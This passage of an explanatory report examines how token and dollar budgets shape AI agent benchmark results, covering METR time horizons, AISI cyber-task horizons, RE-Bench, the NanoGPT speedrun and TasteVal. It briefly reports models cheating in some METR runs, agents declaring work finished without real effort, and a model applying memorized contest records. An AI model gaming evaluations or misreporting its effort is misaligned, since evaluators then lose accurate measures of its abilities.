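Below the crossover point, each of the ten runs is too short to get far.

The large gain on HealthBench is less certain than it looks. For this comparison, the researchers converted HealthBench's points to pass or fail, with 0.38 as the pass mark. They also rescored a sample of answers with two stronger judge models. Where the stronger judges roughly agreed, the original judge's score was more than 0.2 too high on 17% of the answers and more than 0.2 too low on 18%.

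These errors have probably inflated the gain, although the researchers argue that they cancel out. They would in an average, but a task here needs only one passing answer out of ten. A score that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low makes no difference if another answer passes. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original judge accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the gain there is more reliable.

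On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget, though six models are too few to establish each trend. One likely reason is that newer models are more reliable. Suppose an older model solves the tasks within its ability on 40% of runs, and a newer one on 90%. If every run is long enough, ten runs raise the older model's success on those tasks by 59 points and the newer model's by 10. Newer models can also solve harder tasks, which may take more than a tenth of the budget. This could explain why Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short runs than with one long one on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

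Restarts can still help newer models when the budget is larger. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, on 14 open-ended problems such as packing shapes efficiently. Each agent could use up to 100 million tokens per session. The paper compared solutions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning 10 out of 11 comparisons.

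If one group of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, the best attempt overall comes from the larger group 10 times out of 11. Restarting therefore gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens, provided that all attempts use the same number of tokens and never tie. An agent should continue its session if it is gaining faster than this, and start again if it is gaining more slowly.

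At smaller budgets, several of the agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, but with the benchmarks combined, all four were gaining less than that by the largest budgets. On the packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. Those leads correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

Agents can also share a budget by working in teams. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat the best of the separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and it beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one that large. Adding more separate agents or enlarging a single team soon stopped helping, partly because of how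 the agents were organized.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A model's score can rise because it solves new tasks or because it solves the same ones more often. McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between older and newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of successful runs on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens that a success takes. Their regressions imply these changes from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty:

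| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

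On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, the gains in reach were largest for harder tasks. Each model's efficiency figure includes only the tasks it could solve, so the figures cover different tasks for different models. On the hacking tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, compared with 75% fewer when each model is measured on all the tasks it could solve.

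The averages don't show declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Evidence for a ceiling

AISI is working to define what it calls a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model's performance has stopped rising with more compute. Above that budget, a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task.

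Measuring reach requires enough runs to detect rare successes. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task will succeed at least twice in five runs only about 2% of the time, so a tester who requires two successes would almost always leave that task out. With 50 runs, that chance rises to 72%.

A tester who claims that scores have stopped rising should also show that the failed runs used the extra tokens and didn't end because of a limit on turns or time. The curve should stay flat when the tester improves the scaffold, divides the budget among several runs, or gives the model any feedback a real user could provide. The upper bound on the remaining gain should be small.

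HealthBench comes closest to meeting these conditions, since all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. But almost every run ended with repeated answers, and ten runs scored far higher than one, though the judge's errors may explain part of the difference. So the results support a ceiling only for single runs in this scaffold, and the models might do better in another. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap, so their scores are lower bounds.

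Meeting all these conditions takes many runs, but optstop, AISI's tool for deciding when to stop testing, can reduce the number. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that in tests on public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. It tracks uncertainty separately for runs within a task and for tasks within a group, and requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Testers looking for a ceiling need similar caution, because McFadyen and colleagues' threshold for weak growth depends on late successes in 0.3% of runs.

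## Time horizons, token limits and the cost of human work

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it matters most for measures of how long a task a model can handle. METR's time horizon is the best known of these measures. A team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

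The hours measure a task's difficulty for people. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

### Fitting the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success is

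*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting it to 80% gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These imply a *β* of about 0.82 and a 29% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The 29% is an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, those of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, but it always solved another third and never solved the rest.

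METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, treating the human times as exact. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that defeated several people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

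The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the new fit, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

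### The token limits on METR's runs

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt. METR called this its highest budget so far, so the runs behind the 2025 paper had no more than that. Part of the budget offset the scaffold's higher token use per action, which arose because OpenAI's API had no option for generating several outputs at once.

To check whether the limit was high enough, METR recalculated the horizon at every lower token count, treating unfinished runs as failures. The model's gains were modest beyond 5 million tokens, and METR concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help.

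Some of the curves on that chart jump at the end because the scaffold reminds a model to submit when its tokens are nearly gone. A model with a smaller budget would have received the reminder sooner, so the chart probably understates what some models could do with fewer tokens. A flat stretch can also hide progress that the model has not yet submitted.

Other choices changed the estimate more than the last 27 million tokens seem to have. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the horizon fell below an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting runs in which the model had cheated raised it to about 3 hours 48 minutes.

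METR later released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR gives no token limit in the announcement. In its general description of the method, it mentions a limit and a check that each model had enough tokens, but gives no figures for either. Readers therefore can't tell whether the token budget contributed to a change in a model's horizon between the two versions.

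METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. Because the estimates rose for recent models and fell for old ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of estimates share most of their tasks and models.

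### Estimates above 16 hours

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Strong models solve most of these tasks, so the task length at which their success would fall to 50% is near or beyond the end of the data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

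When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. A larger token budget can't solve this problem and might make it worse, since every additional success leaves fewer failures from which to estimate the curve.

METR's position in November 2026 was that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure", as stated in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes an update that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models design evaluations for METR's researchers to score.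 The researchers found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

Extra tokens may also affect performance on such tasks differently. AISI found the largest gains where agents could check their own work, and an agent can't check a research idea with a unit test.

### AISI's cyber horizons at two token caps

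AISI calculates 80% horizons for its narrow hacking tasks, and it has published them at two token caps:

| Tokens allowed per task | Estimate for the current frontier | One recent model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 2 hours | about 40 minutes |
| 50 million | about 14 hours | about 4 hours |

At the frontier, raising the token cap 20-fold lengthened the time horizon sevenfold. If every doubling of the cap had the same proportional effect, each one lengthened the horizon by about 57%. These horizons can't be compared with METR's because the tasks and the required success rate both differ. AISI also fits its curve with a penalty on the estimates, while METR removed a penalty from its own fit in March 2026, calling the penalty a mistake.

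METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, but it tested a model from November 2025, mostly on software tasks. AISI's data include later models, which gain more from large budgets than older ones do. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks or scaffolds.

AISI's frontier trend for models released over the past year is also about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated from models released since late 2024 that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower cap. If that rate also applied to the past year, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling time of about 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

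AISI keeps the low cap of 2.5 million tokens because recent models otherwise succeed too often to give a usable horizon. Under this cap, the horizon reflects both whether a model can do a task and how efficiently it uses tokens. The estimate at 50 million tokens is closer to the model's full ability, but it depends on the few tasks that strong models still fail.

### Human time and the fewest tokens needed

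AISI also compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, attempted by 20 models, and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks, attempted by 11. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. AISI concludes that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, so wasted effort can't fully explain the increase.

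AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It also offers a rule of thumb: a one-minute task costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. The two don't match if the exponent means that tokens grow as human time to that power. Here is what each exponent would give, starting from 5,000 tokens for a minute and counting a week as 40 hours:

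| Tokens grow as human time to the power of | One hour | One week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| 1.43 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's rule of thumb | millions | billions |

Even at 9,000 tokens for a minute, an exponent of 1.0 gives only 540,000 for an hour.

The last exponent in the table, 1.43, is 1 divided by 0.7. It would apply if AISI had fitted the relation the other way round, with human time growing as tokens to the power of 0.7. This matches the figure for an hour and comes closer to the figure for a week. The rule of thumb might also describe typical token use rather than the fewest tokens needed to succeed. AISI lists the technical paper as forthcoming, so for now neither the exponent nor the rule is safe to use for setting a budget.

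The Last Ones offers a rough check of the rule. Its minimum of about 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work is 1.5 million per human hour, which fits "millions" for an hour's work. But if token use grew as steeply as the rule implies, from a million for an hour to a billion for a week, a 20-hour task would need about 270 million. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished within 100 million, so the rule seems too steep here, though this is only one task.

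The method has biases in both directions. Short tasks have many successful runs, so the cheapest one tends to be unusually cheap, which makes the relation look too steep. Token limits remove the most expensive successes on long tasks, which makes the relation look too flat. The method also leaves out tasks that no agent solved.

If the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to human time, 20 times the tokens would be enough for tasks 20 times as long, but AISI's frontier horizon grew only sevenfold. One likely reason is that models failed many of the longer tasks for reasons other than the cap. Another is that an 80% horizon requires most runs to succeed, and a typical run needs more tokens than the run that needs the fewest.

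### Ord's hourly costs

Longer tasks therefore use more tokens, but they also cost more when people do them. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether the cost of agents or the cost of human work is rising faster. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours.

Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending. METR told him that it keeps its runs going until performance levels off, and sometimes far beyond that point, because it wants to find each model's best performance regardless of cost. Ord instead used a METR chart of how several models' horizons grew as their spending limits rose.

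On each curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest. He describes it as the point where diminishing returns set in, though on an S-shaped curve they set in somewhat earlier. As with the cap that gives the lowest cost per success, the model is still improving at the sweet spot, but each further gain costs more than the average so far. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

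These are some of his readings:

| | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost near the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, at 45 minutes | $120, at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350, at 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

For GPT-5, the total rises from about $10 to $240, roughly a 25-fold increase, as the horizon grows 2.7-fold. At its full horizon, o3 would cost nearly three times as much per hour as an engineer and would fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence of exponentially rising hourly costs, and that practical uses of agents would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

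Ord himself noted that the chart covered few models, that the jumps at the ends of the curves made saturation hard to locate, and that METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive older one. He thought the true costs for o3 and GPT-5 might be several times lower.

Liu and colleagues also found that past human contestants kept improving at a faster-than-linear rate on open-ended problems, while agents' improvement slowed. The study measured the quality of solutions instead of task length, so it supports the shape of Ord's curves but not his prices.

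### Longer tasks or more expensive work

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the cost of running a model can grow because it does larger tasks or because it uses more compute on tasks of the same size. Suppose last year's model did a one-hour task for $5 and this year's does a ten-hour task for $50. An engineer paid $120 an hour would also cost ten times as much for the longer task, so the model still costs about 4% as much as the engineer. If the model had cost $500 for the ten-hour task, it would have cost about 42% as much as the engineer.

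Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term inference scaling only for gains that come from spending a larger share of what a person would cost to do the same task. These gains run out as the model's cost approaches the person's. A model that does longer tasks at the same share of human cost can keep improving without becoming less competitive, and Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. Its charts illustrate the distinction with made-up data and don't test it.

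Token counts from METR's public records of individual runs, combined with list prices, give a rough cost for each run, which can be compared with the cost of a person doing the same task. For tasks that models completed near their own 50% horizons, the median run cost was about 3% of the human cost, and this share did not rise as horizons grew. Counting only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay for the task barely slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

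These records also show a problem with Ord's division. The cost on his chart is a limit that applies to every task in the suite, and the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all of them. Raising the limit above $10 lengthened GPT-5's horizon mostly because the model could then finish some tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Dividing that limit by a horizon of about two hours therefore assigns the cost of a very long task to a much shorter one. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, far below Ord's figures, even after allowing for the o1 prices.

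The 3% figure has its own bias, because it leaves out failed runs and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed runs raised the median noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models. At the 50% horizon, each success takes two attempts on average. If failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost 6% of what a human would, excluding the cost of checking the work.

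Ord was right that the last part of a model's horizon is expensive to reach, and a forecast that assumes unlimited spending may overstate what is practical at first. His dollar figures are too high for typical tasks, and METR's records don't support his claim that hourly costs have been rising from one model to the next. The records are consistent with Redwood's suspicion about 2025, but they come from tasks with automatic checks and from runs that nobody tried to make cheap.

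AISI's two caps show how both arguments can hold at once. At the price of its Claude Opus 4.6 runs, about $85 for 100 million tokens, the caps would cost these amounts, with human work at Ord's $120 an hour:

| Cap | Cost of using it all | Horizon | Cost of human work | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | $2 | 2 hours | $240 | 0.9% |
| 50 million tokens | $43 | 14 hours | $1,680 | 2.5% |

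The share nearly triples, which is inference scaling by Redwood's definition. Each share is a limit divided by a horizon, as in Ord's calculation, so the shares probably overstate the cost of a typical task. Even so, a tester could raise the larger limit tenfold and still pay less per attempt than the human work would cost.

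## Giving agents and people the same budget in RE-Bench and the NanoGPT speedrun

Comparing an agent's cost with a person's is simplest when both finish the same task. But much research work, such as making a program faster or reducing a model's errors, has no definite end point. Testers can instead give agents and people the same budget and compare their results, as METR did in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks.

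### Eight hours per person on RE-Bench

METR's Neev Parikh described RE-Bench in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 podcast interview. Two tasks are to make code faster, three are to produce a model with fewer prediction errors, and two are to produce a model that gives better answers. One of the tasks is to speed up a training script without changing the model it produces. Another is to build a language model without division or exponentiation, so that nobody can copy a standard solution.

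A score of 0 means no improvement on the program METR supplied, and a score of 1 means matching a solution that the task's author spent days developing. The first gains are easy by design, and an exceptional solver can score above 1.

METR recruited experts from its professional network, leading PhD programs and its own job applicants. It matched each person to a task in their field, and most did a single task for eight hours. They could use the internet and chatbots, and they had the same hardware as the agents, up to six H100s (Nvidia data center chips).

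METR gave agents and people equal time instead of equal money because that was simpler. With a dollar budget, it would have wanted to vary spending on chips and on labor separately, which is hard to do with human participants.

No run lasted more than eight hours, so METR built larger budgets out of repeated attempts and kept the best result, a form of best-of-n. For agents that restarted every 30 minutes, the budgets worked like this:

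| Total time | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | best of 4 runs | one person's result after two hours |
| 8 hours | best of 16 runs | one person's final result |
| 32 hours | best of 64 runs | best of four people |
| 64 hours | best of 128 runs | best of eight people |

METR also tried two-hour agent runs. Parikh said that, for every model, 16 fresh half-hour runs did much better than one eight-hour run because agents tended to get stuck repeating their first approach.

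With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to *Technical Performance*, a chapter from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents. The agents led early partly because experts spent most of the first two hours reading and getting familiar with the task, while an agent could write and test a solution within minutes. With eight hours, the agents ranked between roughly the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts, so people had probably overtaken them by then.

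The human result at 32 hours comes from four people who each spent time getting familiar with the problem. One person working for 32 hours would have done that only once and might have made more progress. RE-Bench therefore doesn't show how much an expert gains from a fourth day on the same problem.

These results are also out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which converts METR's later run records to pass or fail, lists an average success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for Opus 4.5.

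### Becker on adequate budgets

METR's researchers had expected the 2024 agents' curves to flatten quickly. Joel Becker, writing as joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* (2026), recalls that the curve seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but kept rising when the team collected more data.

The rise came from adding attempts, since a single attempt typically leveled off over time. Agents could see their scores on most RE-Bench tasks as they worked, so a simple scaffold could run one attempt after another and keep the best.

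Becker argues that many benchmarks give agents too little labor. He considers a budget adequate if the agent can keep spending until its performance levels off or, for someone who cares about cost, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task. He thinks three benchmarks fall short:

| Benchmark | Work | Agent's effort | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | A quarter of the human time limit | The best of three attempts by PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent |
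| WeirdML | 19 unusual machine-learning problems | At most a few dollars per run | A few hours per task, by its author's estimate, or hundreds of dollars |
| PostTrainBench | Improving a language model within 10 hours on one H100 | Several models stopped after 2 to 4 hours | The developers' own versions, which cost orders of magnitude more |

The PaperBench limits may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best agents stopped improving after a few hours. Becker expects that models from a year later could make use of far more time, and that recent models might reach the top of WeirdML with a human-sized budget. He didn't rerun the benchmarks to test these predictions.

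A different problem in PostTrainBench is that its agents stopped with most of their time unused. Longer runs tended to score higher, but the models that kept working may have been better models. Prompting the same model to continue, or restarting it, would better test whether the extra hours help.

Agents and people given the same amount of time also cost different amounts of money. Parikh guessed, with little confidence, that an agent's tokens on RE-Bench cost between a few dollars and tens of dollars an hour, far less than an expert's pay. Becker expects agents to look considerably better when testers compare total cost.

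### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that counts human pay, tokens and the computation used for experiments in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which its improvement equals what a person would achieve with the same money. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

This assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, and the person to a slower picker who can reach the whole tree.

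Suppose the improvements within an agent's reach would make a program 2% faster in total, and every $1,000 finds about 63% of whatever is left of them. After *x* dollars, the agent's speedup in percent is

*A*(*x*) = 2 × (1 − e^(−*x*/1000)).

If a person needs $2,500 for each 1%, the human speedup is *H*(*x*) = *x*/2500.

| Budget | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.79% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 1.26% | 0.40% |
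| $2,500 | 1.84% | 1.00% |
| $5,000 | 1.99% | 2.00% |
| $10,000 | 2.00% | 4.00% |

The curves cross just below $5,000, which is the expenditure horizon. Spending another $5,000 on the agent would add only about 0.01 points, because it has already found nearly everything it can reach. So a second run doesn't double the gain, even when the first was excellent value. For the same reason, an agent will have a shorter horizon if another agent has already worked on the program.

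Human costs are hard to estimate, so it is worth checking what an error would do:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Expenditure horizon | Speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | $2,200 | 1.8% |
| $2,500 | $5,000 | 2.0% |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 2.0% |

Halving or doubling the human cost changes the horizon by about the same factor but barely changes the speedup. METR makes the same argument for treating the speedup as the more robust result. The argument depends on the agent's curve flattening before it crosses the human curve.

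### What a 1% speedup costs in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. According to METR's history of the contest, contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The official list credits four of these records partly to AI agents. Nobody disclosed what those agents spent or how many of their attempts failed, so we can't tell from the records whether the agents were good value.

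To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took about 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR scaled them all up. The scaled estimates averaged about 16 hours per 1% for records since January 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

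The price stayed surprisingly steady as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR doubts it would stay steady over a much wider range, so the straight line for humans is only a local approximation.

The figure leaves out the contributors' computing costs, but each contributor had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, so including these costs would change little. It also leaves out thinking time, which is a bigger omission. One contributor estimated about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion across 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. The six records took an average of 24 hours of direct work, so the true cost of this person's records could easily be twice METR's figure.

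### Six agent runs of up to $10,000

METR started six models from record 78 of the NanoGPT speedrun, which takes about 86 seconds. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days and continuous access to 32 H100s. The scaffold prompted the agents to keep going because they often said they were finished without trying very hard.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending. METR thinks its setup encouraged the agents to run too many experiments. It thinks a better setup would reach the same speedups for less money, but doubts that it would make the largest speedups much higher.

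The agents' own progress curves overstated their gains. Training times vary by chance, and a record of the best result so far keeps the lucky measurements. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, so it had many chances to get one. METR therefore took every solution reported as an improvement and reran it at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

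Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest final speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Some of these gains came from changes that worked only for this exact contest. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once it was very close to the target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

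Models can also gain an unfair advantage if they have memorized later records. In earlier runs that started from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, including one from record 14. METR left those runs out of its main results and found no sign that any model had memorized records after number 78. Starting from record 78 probably shortened the horizons, though, because that record already includes some work by agents.

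METR recalculated the two best models' horizons with different human prices:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

From the second row to the third, the human price rises fourfold and the real agents' horizons rise about as much, as with the invented agent. Opus 4.8's $14,400 is more than METR allowed for a run, so the figure presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would gain nothing after its money ran out.

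In the first row, lowering the human price from $2,500 to $1,000 cuts Opus 4.8's horizon to less than a twentieth of its previous value, because after its first $120, the agent spent more than $1,000 on each further 1%. The order of the two models also reverses.

These figures limit how much a twofold error in the human cost could matter. An agent's validated speedup can't fall as it spends more, so Opus 4.8's speedup at the crossing must lie between the values in neighboring rows. If people really cost $5,000 per 1%, its horizon would be about $6,600 to $7,200. If they cost $1,250, it could be anywhere from $150 to $1,650. Overestimating the human cost could therefore distort the horizon much more than underestimating it. METR left out thinking time, which suggests that the human cost is an underestimate.

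Even the longest of these horizons is small next to the roughly $250,000 of labor that METR estimates people put into the contest up to April 2026. The agents also worked alone in these runs, so the results don't measure how much faster a person could progress with an agent's help.

### METR's other measures

An expenditure horizon exists only if the curves cross. Suppose a second, hypothetical agent makes steady progress at $1,000 for each 1%, while people still need $2,500. The agent wins at every budget and has no horizon. A tester who stopped at $10,000 could report only that any horizon was above $10,000.

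In a separate review of measures, METR lists several alternatives, and some of them still work in this case. Here they are for both invented agents:

| Measure | First agent, which runs out of ideas | Second agent, which keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending ($2,000) | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Spending at a fixed score (1%) | $690 | $1,000 |
| Human-equivalent spending for the agent's $2,000 | $4,300 | $5,000 |
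| Expenditure horizon | $5,000 | none |
| Largest cost saving | $2,400 | no limit |
| Human cost divided by agent cost, at 1% | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Most benchmarks report the score an agent reaches with a fixed amount of spending. Comparing how much agents spend to reach a fixed score ranks the first agent higher, because it can easily achieve a 1% speedup. Neither measure needs human data.

Human-equivalent spending is what it would have cost for people to achieve the agent's result. Opus 4.8's full run on NanoGPT produced a 1.5% speedup, which at $2,500 per 1% would have cost $3,750 from people, while the run itself could cost up to $10,000. Counting only the changes the maintainer would accept lowers the human-equivalent figure to about $2,250. The agent was good value at first, but by the end of a full-length run the same money would have bought a larger speedup from people.

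The cost saving is measured at the point where stopping the agent saves the most money. For the first agent, that point comes after about $1,600, when it has achieved a speedup that would have cost $4,000 from people. After that, each further gain costs more from the agent than from people, so a lab that wanted to save money would switch to people. By the $5,000 horizon, the agent's early savings are gone.

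The ratio in the last row can be calculated without a crossing point, and METR notes that it remains useful when agents outperform people at every budget. But it can vary with the target speedup. For the first agent, it falls from 3.6 at a 1% speedup to 2.0 at 1.8%, and the agent never reaches 2%.

METR took its NanoGPT horizons from runs with budgets of up to $10,000, but an agent that knew it had only $3,000 might have chosen different experiments. METR says agents and people should ideally both know their budgets.

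### TasteVal and scarce experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) kept computation for experiments equal but did not limit how many tokens the models could write. It was designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results, separately from how well it writes code. The model being tested, or the human expert, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back.

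The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the researchers used the best attempt as the baseline. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and were each paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting.

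The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 H100 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. When the model finishes behind the expert, the researchers instead find how soon the expert passed the model's final score. For recent models, they compare the model with Claude Opus 5.0 and multiply by Opus 5.0's result against the experts, instead of comparing the model with people directly.

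Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result. The human baseline was demanding because the researchers averaged the model's six runs on each task but used only the best human attempt.

A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model's results were 2.3 times as good, because the multiplier reflects how soon a model reaches good results. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts, measured from a weak starting solution, have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

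The equal budget covers only the chips. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, whose pay made up almost all of the higher figure. Matching total cost would give the model about 32 times as much to spend. Spending more on thinking may help somewhat. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, for 53% more money. The interval for that ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

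The tasks also came with a fast, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

### Why NanoGPT and TasteVal give different answers

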